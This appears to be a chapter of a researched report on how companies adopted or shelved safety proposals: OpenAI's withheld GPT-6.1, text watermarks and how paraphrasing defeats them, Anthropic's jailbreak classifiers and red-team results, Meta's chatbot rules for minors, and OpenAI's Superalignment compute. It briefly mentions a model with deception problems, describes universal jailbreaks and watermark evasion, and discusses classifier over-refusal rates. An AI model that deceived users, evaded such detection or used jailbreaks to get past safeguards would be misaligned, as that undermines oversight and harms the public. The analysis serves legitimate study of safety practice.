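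Outside pressure was at its strongest when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. Researchers had resigned and issued public warnings, a senator had written to Altman, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Altman himself was calling for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model with known deception problems would have been awkward. The case of the long-running model shows that a company can hold back a model without such pressure, at least when the decision affects only employees.

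OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 was ready about a month after the date planned for GPT-6.1. A company loses much less by skipping one version in a fast series than by canceling its only new product of the year. But the previous version was also available in both cases where OpenAI went ahead, so having an alternative doesn't guarantee caution either. Five decisions by one company can't show how much each condition matters, particularly since most of the conditions occurred together in August and September.

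OpenAI restored access to the long-running model, released Astra within a month and replaced GPT-6.1 with a successor, so none of the three decisions shows whether it would permanently abandon an important model.

### The stopped launches that stay private

Companies largely choose which of these decisions outsiders hear about. OpenAI described the long-running model's failures only after it had fixed them to its satisfaction, and used them to support its approach to deployment. The public might not have learned about GPT-6.1 that day if The Wall Street Journal had not reported it first. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a company's announcements how many launches it has stopped.

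Public accounts may overstate or understate how often companies stop launches for safety reasons. A stopped launch makes a company look responsible, especially when politicians are considering new laws, so executives have a reason to publicise it. But doing so also reveals unreleased products and embarrassing failures, which they may prefer to keep quiet. Many stops may leave no public trace because the company rejected the product before setting a launch date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but outsiders can't tell a safety delay from an ordinary one unless the company identifies it. Amodei similarly writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

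Bad decisions that reviews failed to stop are even harder to count, because they become visible only if the harm does. To find out how often reviews delay or stop launches, somebody would need a list of every launch reviewed, with the test results at the time and the decision. An assessor with an employee's access could compile this list and publish the totals without revealing any unreleased product.

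## Text watermarks and misuse classifiers from research to product

Outsiders can rarely compare a safety proposal with the product that came out of it, because the proposal stays inside the company. Text watermarks and misuse classifiers are exceptions, since researchers published early designs of both. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets someone with a secret key tell that the model probably wrote a text. A *misuse classifier* is a separate model that reads conversations and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI had a working text watermark in 2022 but didn't announce one for ChatGPT until October 2026, and then only for the European Union. Google put a similar watermark into its Gemini chatbot in 2024. Anthropic took its classifiers from an impractical prototype to a product launch in less than a year.

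### How Aaronson's watermark works

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave to work at OpenAI in 2022, and a text watermark became his main project there. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said the watermark could make it harder to cheat on essays, flood blogs with propaganda or frame someone by imitating their writing. Most misuses he could think of depended on hiding the AI's involvement, so he hoped one tool would work against most of them.

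A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the company's server then draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random draw with a secret calculation. A function with a secret key takes a candidate token and the few tokens before it, and returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The server picks the token with the largest value of

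r^(1/p)

Suppose the text so far reads "The path was steep and", and the model is considering three words.

| Next word | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| muddy | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| long | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The server writes "muddy", although "narrow" was more probable. After a different phrase, the function would return different numbers and another word might win. Over many phrases, each word wins exactly as often as the model intended. To see why, note that the chance of a token's value falling below *x* is x^p. The probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1 − *p*, so the chance that all their values fall below *x* is x^(1 − p). The chance that a given token wins is therefore

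∫₀¹ p·x^(p − 1) · x^(1 − p) dx = ∫₀¹ p dx = p

To check a text, the company recomputes *r* for each token and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). "Muddy" contributes −ln(0.2), or 1.61, while "narrow" would have contributed 0.92. In unwatermarked text, *r* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the average contribution is 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the scheme tends to pick tokens with a large *r*. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With four it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. With only one possible token it is 1, the same as in unwatermarked text.

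The watermark therefore depends on the model having a free choice of tokens. A text of 200 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options, would score about 300. Ordinary text of that length scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so the two are easy to tell apart. If only a fifth of the tokens involve such a choice and the rest are forced, the expected score drops to 220. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would then catch fewer than 20% of the watermarked ones, though with 1,000 tokens it would catch nearly 80%. Factual writing, mathematics and code leave the model less choice than an essay does, so their watermark is weaker.

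OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal. Small edits did little to weaken the signal because each one affects only the numbers for nearby tokens. But Aaronson acknowledged in the same lecture that the scheme could not detect text that another AI had paraphrased.

Instead of watermarking text, OpenAI could have stored everything its models wrote and searched the archive on request. Aaronson saw a privacy problem with this, since search results might reveal how other people had used the model. The archive would also contain text that anyone could have written, such as a list of prime numbers.

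### Why OpenAI held the watermark back

Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases. A student in the audience asked if he could delay it until May 2026, when the student would have graduated. OpenAI added the watermark in October 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's text watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, and that OpenAI had been debating its release for about two years. Willison (2024) thinks two surveys described in the article best explain the delay. In April 2023, a survey commissioned by OpenAI found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The same month, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

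Watermarking would mostly benefit the public, but OpenAI would lose customers. The 30% figure measures only what users said they would do, and using ChatGPT less could mean anything from skipping one essay to cancelling a subscription. If those users cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by about 6%. That would still worry a company whose product managers were later aiming for 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users' answers also depended on what rivals did, so a company might refuse to go first even if it would accept a watermark on every chatbot.

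OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the method highly accurate, even after limited paraphrasing, but easy for bad actors to defeat by having another model reword the text. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-written text in 10,000 would flag 10,000 in every 100 million.

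These are real weaknesses, although Aaronson had explained the problem with rewording in 2022 and still wanted to release the tool. A watermark can still catch a student who copies and pastes, even if a careful propagandist can evade it. The worry about stigma is harder to dismiss, because a teacher may treat detected AI use as proof of cheating.

OpenAI was also considering *metadata*, a signed record of where a file came from. A valid signature can't appear by accident, so metadata avoids false positives. But it protects very little text, because copying words out of a chat window doesn't copy the record.

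OpenAI instead released measures mostly for images and audio, which it considered riskier than text at the time. It started adding metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that its images would also carry SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and previewed a public tool for checking them. Audio followed in July 2026. These measures may well help against faked photographs and recordings, but they don't address essays or written propaganda, two of the main uses Aaronson had in mind.

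### How Google shipped a similar idea

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, a text version of its SynthID watermark, and Google put it into Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in Nature.

SynthID-Text picks each token through a tournament. The model draws several candidates at random according to its usual probabilities, so the same token can appear more than once. A secret function that depends on the preceding tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher number wins, and chance settles ties. The winners go on to another round with new secret numbers, until one token is left.

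In a single round with two equally likely words, both draws produce the same word half the time, and that word has a 50% chance of carrying a 1. Otherwise the draws differ, and the chance that at least one of the words carries a 1 is 75%. The overall chance that the winner carries a 1 is therefore 62.5%, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A detector looks for this excess over many tokens and rounds.

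Several design choices protected text quality and speed, sometimes by making the watermark harder to detect. With two candidates per match, each word stays as likely as before when averaged over the secret numbers. Larger matches would strengthen the watermark but distort the model's choices, and Google used the undistorted version in Gemini. If the same few words recur in a reply, SynthID-Text can leave the next choice unmarked to keep the model from repeating itself. The team also adapted the method to speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. They could preserve either its full speed or the full strength of the watermark. In their test on a small model, the watermark added less than 1% to the time per token.

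Google then tested the watermark on real users by comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The ratings differed by only hundredths of a percentage point, which could easily be chance. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

The live trial is good evidence that watermarking didn't make Gemini noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence about errors that users can't see, because user ratings can miss problems, as they did with the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. The trial also didn't measure how often Google could recognise Gemini's text after people edited it and used it elsewhere. Google's favourable ratings don't contradict OpenAI's unfavourable survey, because Google's users rated answers, while OpenAI asked its users how they would feel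 about the watermark.

Quality and speed don't explain well why only Google shipped a watermark, because Aaronson's scheme, like Google's, preserves the model's probabilities, works outside the model and needs little computing. Google may have had less to lose, since ChatGPT was much more popular than Gemini, or may have cared more about recognising AI text because it runs a search engine. Neither company has published enough about its decision to settle this.

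### What the European marking duty changed

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a machine-readable form. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that the duty applied from 2 August 2026 for newly launched systems and from 2 December for those already on the market. About 190 organisations signed a code of practice on how to comply.

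On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presented the company's new watermark as a response to the law. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that eligible ChatGPT users in the EU would get the watermark over the following weeks, as would users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text would stay unmarked by default. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default.

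OpenAI calls the method textGrain and reports, without giving figures, that it was at least as good as the alternatives it tested, including SynthID's text version. At a target of 1% false positives, its detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, but it did substantially worse on mathematics. These results are consistent with the 99.9% reported in 2024, which applied only when there was enough text.

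Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. We would expect a steep drop if the watermark's secret numbers each depend on several tokens. If each number depends on five neighbouring tokens and an editor changes a quarter of all tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the numbers remain intact. A student who seriously revises a ChatGPT draft may therefore evade detection unintentionally.

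Anthropic had no text watermark before European law required one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text and traces this family of methods to Aaronson's proposal. The law required the watermark only for Europeans, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers older models too, although on some of them it may not work reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

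Google was already watermarking Gemini's text. It has also released its text watermarking code for other developers (InfoQ, 2026). They can use it to mark their own models' text, but they can't check for Gemini's watermark without Google's key.

A watermark is useful only if someone can check for it. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply for its detector, but has not released it on the public web because it could make mistakes. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

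OpenAI had long been reluctant to offer a public detector. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson says the simplest approach would be a website where anyone could paste in a text, but OpenAI feared that attackers would use it too. Restricting the detector makes evasion harder and reduces false accusations, but it also prevents most people who receive a suspicious text from checking it.

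Stigma also remains a concern. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's watermark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only translated or proofread. A translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. A scientist who writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English could therefore appear to have had Claude write it. The law doesn't require marking for standard editing such as grammar fixes (The Next Web, 2026). Claude's watermark can still end up in the corrected words, but light corrections usually change too few words for it to be detected.

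The duty to tell readers about AI is much narrower than the duty to mark text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty to tell readers generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could thus lawfully publish an AI-written article with a watermark that its readers have no way to detect.

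The protection Aaronson proposed survives mostly as a way for approved organisations to recognise long, lightly edited texts from certain companies' models. This can help a researcher who studies propaganda or a university with access to a detector, but it won't stop propagandists who use a model without a watermark. The watermark is off by default for ChatGPT users outside the EU, so it offers almost no protection there, however good the technology is.

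### How Anthropic's classifiers became usable

Anthropic developed its *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. The greatest concern was *universal jailbreaks*, which work on nearly any question, because somebody trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, including harmless ones on similar subjects, and rewrites them in different languages and styles. The team then trains two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears,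 staff can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic tested a prototype in 2024 by offering rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a single approach that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

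The team therefore retrained the classifiers, and the January 2025 paper reports the results. Claude alone blocked 14% of 10,000 attacks written by an AI model, and Claude with the new classifiers blocked 95.6%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They increased computing costs by 23.7%.

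In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with such classifiers as part of a stricter level of protection under its safety framework. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require this level, but could no longer rule that out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that uses less compute.

The successor works in two stages. A very small classifier reads Claude's internal signals while Claude processes a conversation. Claude computes these signals anyway, so this stage adds almost no computation. If the small classifier flags something suspicious, a larger one examines the user's message and the reply together. A false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check, so the small classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users. The distress safeguard in the opening example had a similar design,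 and its reviewers worried about the cost of running the more careful model. Here the larger classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic.

| Version | Result against attacks | Over-refusal | Added computing | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of testing | Too high for a product | Too high for a product | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
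| January 2025 paper | 95.6% of AI-written attacks blocked | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% | The same, with chemical weapons as the main test case |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No rate in the launch announcement | No rate in the launch announcement | No figure in the launch announcement | The same, with a focus on long weapons-related tasks |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real traffic | About 1% | The same |

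The results against attacks can't be compared directly because the 95.6% was measured on a fixed set of attacks, whereas the people who tested the first and last versions could learn from each failure. This difference matters in practice. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with classifiers in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

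A classifier that blocks 95.6% of attempts may still not stop an attacker who can keep trying, so it has to be part of a larger system that detects repeated attempts and closes the accounts making them.

The improvement in cost and over-refusal is clearer. A refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 mistaken refusals in a million harmless conversations, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. Anthropic produced all these figures, but it had good reason to measure over-refusal carefully, because customers would complain if the real rate were much higher.

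### Did the narrow scope cost protection?

The classifiers that Anthropic launched in May 2025 covered weapons capable of mass casualties, and left fraud, self-harm and most other dangers to the model's ordinary training and other safeguards. They were meant mainly to prevent extended help with a whole process, not to block every isolated fact that anyone could look up.

The prototype already focused on weapons, which researchers had chosen because a single success could be catastrophic, so little of this looks like a broad proposal that product managers cut down. Anthropic's framework also tied its stricter protections to this kind of danger. The main change between the prototype and the launch was fewer mistakes on harmless requests, and without that improvement there would have been no product.

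A broader version could have been very hard to ship in 2025. If Anthropic had added nine more topics and each had raised refusals by the same 0.38 points, the total increase would have been 3.8 points, or roughly one more refusal in every 26 conversations. Some topics would probably have raised refusals by more. Few people ask for detailed help with nerve agents for innocent reasons, but programmers ask about security flaws every day, and their questions can look much like an attacker's.

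Narrowing therefore seems to have made deployment possible, at least at first. It leaves some people unprotected, such as the victims of a fraudster who uses Claude to write messages, but a classifier that couldn't be deployed wouldn't have protected them either. At the 2026 error rate, ten topics would add only about 0.5%, which weakens the case for staying narrow. Anthropic has since restricted cybersecurity as well as biology in Claude Fable 5.2.

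### Why one idea shipped and another stalled

Computing costs can't explain the long delay to OpenAI's watermark. A watermark needs hardly any extra computing, yet Anthropic's classifiers shipped first, even though early versions added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model.

User reaction fits the record better. A classifier interrupts a small share of conversations, and companies don't want to keep the attackers it targets as customers. A watermark marks everyone's text and may expose paying customers who would rather not reveal that they used AI. Many people were upset when Anthropic published the details of its watermark in August 2026, according to Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), even though Google appeared to have been doing something similar already. Google's experience suggests that users may not leave over a watermark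 they rarely think about.

The classifiers also helped Anthropic sell its models. The company's framework required stronger safeguards before the release of a model that might give serious help with weapons, so the safety team's work made a launch easier to approve. By contrast, OpenAI could release every version of ChatGPT without a text watermark until the EU changed the rules.

The evidence for the effect of the law is unusually good. OpenAI had the technology for years, announced it for ChatGPT two months after the marking duty began, and limited the default to the region where the duty applies. User dislike of watermarks presumably doesn't differ much between regions, and the computing cost is the same, so neither probably explains the regional limit. But the law can't explain why Google marked Gemini's text more than two years before the duty applied, and no comparable law required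 Anthropic to release its classifiers in May 2025.

The watermark and the classifiers differ in the harm they address, the people they inconvenience and the rules that applied to them. Any of these differences could explain the different outcomes, and two ideas at three companies are too few cases to tell which did. It also matters that a company can show that a classifier blocked an attack, whereas the benefit of a watermark depends on other people checking texts elsewhere.

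Anthropic may now be able to test the prediction that worried OpenAI. Outside the EU, Claude's text carries a watermark and ChatGPT's normally doesn't. This is nearly the situation OpenAI described to its users in 2023, with Anthropic at the disadvantage. If nearly 30% of users object strongly enough to use a watermarked product less, American customers who mostly use Claude for writing should have reduced their use since August 2026 by more than those who use it for code, where the watermark is sparser. Changes in the models and their prices would complicate the comparison, but actual use would still be better evidence than a survey.

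## Court records, leaked documents and accounts by former staff

Unlike the watermark and classifier designs, most safety proposals become public only if an employee leaks them or a court orders the company to hand them over. Several disputes at Meta (called Facebook until 2021) and OpenAI became public this way. The records show what staff asked for and sometimes who refused, but the people who release them usually want to prove that the company did wrong.

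### Facebook's attempts to reduce division

In 2017, Facebook set up a task force called Common Ground to study whether the site was dividing its users and what to do about it. New "Integrity Teams" worked on fake news, spam and clickbait. According to a 2016 internal presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came through the company's own recommendation tools. In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal article, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reconstructed what happened to the teams' proposals.

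The Common Ground team suggested that if two members of a parenting group fought about vaccines, moderators could move the argument to a temporary subgroup. It also wanted Facebook to recommend a wider range of groups than people would normally encounter. The team warned that such changes might reduce engagement (the time people spent on the site and how much they liked, shared and commented), and it called some of its ideas "antigrowth".

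Major proposals to change how Facebook ranked posts needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees nicknamed this review "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments couldn't agree, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg decided. The policy team's objections ended work on a system for classifying extremely partisan content. The review also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

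A proposal called Sparing Sharing survived in a weaker form. Facebook's ranking system gave someone who interacted with 1,500 posts far more influence than someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were unusually partisan, and some were in use for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the news feed's Integrity Team, wanted to reduce the spread of content that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought this would also help against spam and Russian-style election interference.

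Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, reportedly asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told staff to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. If the full version had halved this content's extra reach, and the effect was proportional to the weighting, the approved version would have reduced it by only 10%. Zuckerberg also asked staff not to bring him anything like that again, and Uribe left within the year.

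Kaplan didn't remember the Girl Scout example but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. He described his role as bringing "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, said engineers might let their politics influence the platform without it. In the United States, many of the proposals affected conservatives more, partly because the far right had more of the accounts and publishers the teams were trying to restrain. Uribe said the opposite was true in other countries.

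Rosen (2020), who was in charge of integrity at Facebook, replied the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization*. He accused the newspaper of ignoring dozens of changes that drew on the research. Facebook had restricted which groups it recommended, reduced the reach of misleading links and given posts by friends and family priority over news. He said Facebook had created the review because critics complained that technology companies failed to anticipate how people might misuse new products, and he did not dispute the account of Sparing Sharing.

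His list shows that some protections were adopted, but not how well they worked. Prioritizing friends and family had the side effect of rewarding outrage in the redesigned feed. Facebook's data scientists later worked on ways to stop this, but Zuckerberg resisted some of their fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement.

Internal documents from the time support the 2016 finding and Common Ground's warning about engagement. The details about the Girl Scout troop and the 80% cut come from people who later described the discussions to reporters, although Uribe confirmed that he had argued for the proposal. Nobody has published a test of the full version against the weaker one, so it isn't clear how much protection Facebook gave up.

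### Meta's chatbots and minors

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what the company's chatbots could say. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed such passages after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. Meta said it had approved them in error.

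Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had signed off on the standards, according to Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025). The permission could have been a mistake in a document of about 200 pages, but if so, reviewers on several teams missed it. In September, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) asked Zuckerberg how Meta had produced and approved the document.

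Messages from early 2024 show that staff had argued about romantic chatbots well before this. The messages became public in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state sued in December 2023, before Meta released the chatbots, and a judge did not let it add chatbot records until November 2025. Meta had called adding them so close to the trial "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

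*Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (DZRH News, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes many of the messages. The table compares what staff wanted with what followed.

| What staff wanted | Decision in early 2024, according to the messages | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18 | Zuckerberg reportedly agreed | In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters |
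| Stricter limits on sexual conversations | Block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, but be "less restrictive than proposed" | Meta restricted romantic conversations with teenagers after the August 2025 leak |
| Let parents turn off generative AI | Rejected | In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off AI characters, but not its AI assistant |

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents and said that even these show Zuckerberg opposing explicit chatbots for younger users and romantic underage characters for adults. Stone is right that Zuckerberg didn't reject every restriction, but exactly what Zuckerberg decided is uncertain because he wrote none of the messages that the state cited. On parental controls, an employee wrote that managers in the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". The message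 is good evidence that staff asked for the controls and that managers refused, but weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons.

Some senior staff also objected on commercial grounds. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that. He also predicted a public backlash. Ethics staff in the interview studies made similar arguments, but Clegg's did not prevent the launch.

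Meta announced parental controls about 19 months after the employees' exchange. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Mosseri and Wang said parents would be able to block some or all AI characters and see the topics their children discussed with the characters. The AI assistant would stay available, with default protections for teenagers. Keeping it may have been sensible, since teenagers can use an assistant for homework, but the employees had wanted parents to be able to turn off all generative AI.

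In January 2026, before the controls for AI characters were ready, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. It also suspended access for users who claimed to be adults but whom its software flagged as probably younger. The suspension probably protected many more teenagers than the planned controls would have, because parents didn't have to do anything. Meta said the suspension was temporary while it built a better version. It announced the suspension three days before the messages became public and shortly before the trial, but the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused it.

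Meta kept adding measures for parents. By July, it had introduced alerts about conversations involving suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October, it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics of conversations but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). This limit preserves some privacy for teenagers, but it may hide how serious a conversation was.

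### What the New Mexico trial established

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total. Jurors took less than a day to decide after a trial of nearly seven weeks, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*. Meta had argued that it deceived nobody because it repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards.

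The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, and the jury ruled on whether Meta had treated consumers unfairly. It didn't rule on whether Zuckerberg should have accepted his safety staff's advice about chatbots, so the verdict doesn't settle the dispute over the 2024 messages.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and adopt new safeguards, including restrictions on AI chatbots. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the order covers only children in New Mexico, sets no deadline for the new features and faces an appeal. The judge declined to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll because competitors also use them and limiting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. AI companies make a similar argument when they tie their safety commitments to what rivals do. He also left mandatory age verification to the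 legislature, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), but ordered Meta to improve how it estimates age.

Later that month, Meta settled with most other states for up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It agreed to set daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off and to block its apps at night by default. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to do the same, since teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Legal pressure can produce the strong defaults that safety staff often fail to get through internal review.

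Evidence from a lawsuit can also make a company look worse than it was. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content rules up to 67% of the time. The product never launched, according to the revised headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), so the 67% figure doesn't measure how often children encountered such replies in a released product. NYU Tandon's summary, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, presents the results as a failure to protect children, but a bad result before a launch may mean that the testing worked.

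Some older documents show a refusal that Meta later reversed. In July 2020, an employee listed protections for children that Facebook had but Instagram lacked. Meta's reason was that it didn't want to stop parents and older relatives from contacting younger family members on Facebook. The employee found this "less than compelling" and thought Meta was sacrificing safety for growth, according to Fortune (2024). Eight months later, Instagram announced limits on messages from adults to minors. Neither the 2020 document nor the announcement alone shows that the change came months after staff had warned about the gap.

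### Meta automates its risk reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously examined most updates before release. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, along with requirements to meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

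Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions, would automate only low-risk ones and would keep human reviewers for new or complex issues. NPR reported that the internal documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create more risk.

Automation could still improve the process. If 95% of updates are harmless, a system that approves most of them immediately gives specialists more time for the rest. But if 50 in every 1,000 updates are risky and the system misclassifies 10% of those as routine, five risky updates would go out without specialist review. The system also depends heavily on the product team's answers, because it can't assess a danger that nobody mentions in the questionnaire.

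In October 2025, Meta told staff in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs there because automated checks had replaced much of the manual work. It said the new process gave more accurate and reliable results. Meta has not published the error rates that outsiders would need to test that claim, such as how often the system and a human expert disagree about the same update.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

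A company can approve a safety project and then give it too few people or computers. A New York Times analysis of about 1,400 pages of company documents, reprinted by West Hawaii Today (2024), found that Meta executives had rejected employees' pleas to hire more safety staff and strengthen protections for young people.

At OpenAI, the dispute was about computing power. In July 2023, the company announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

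Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The wording of the promise makes it hard to say when OpenAI would have broken it. The company could have provided 5% of its 2023 total each year, or most of the promised amount in the last year. The promise was also for a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if that power grew fivefold, the full amount would be only 4% of the new total.

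Leike resigned that month. He said publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left at about the same time. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it and moved its work to other research groups.

Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that the company was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed to the company's work on safe deployment and said they would delay releases if necessary to meet its safety standards. Neither reply included the amount of computing power the team had received.

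OpenAI promised the computing power in its own announcement. The evidence that it fell short comes from personal accounts, most of them anonymous, and no published record shows how many chips the team requested or received. The anonymous accounts agree with Leike's, which makes a serious shortfall likely. If OpenAI had delivered the computing power, it could easily disprove the claim by publishing the amount.

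A company can be right to give a team less computing power than it wants, because some experiments aren't worth their cost. But OpenAI chose the 20% figure itself and used it to recruit researchers. A company that later decides the work needs less could say so and explain why.

### What people say when they leave

Former employees can describe meetings that left no record, and some do so under oath. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a California jury in August 2026 that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Fortune, 2026). Béjar has also tested Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, but he last worked with the company in 2021 and has no inside experience of its decisions on chatbots.

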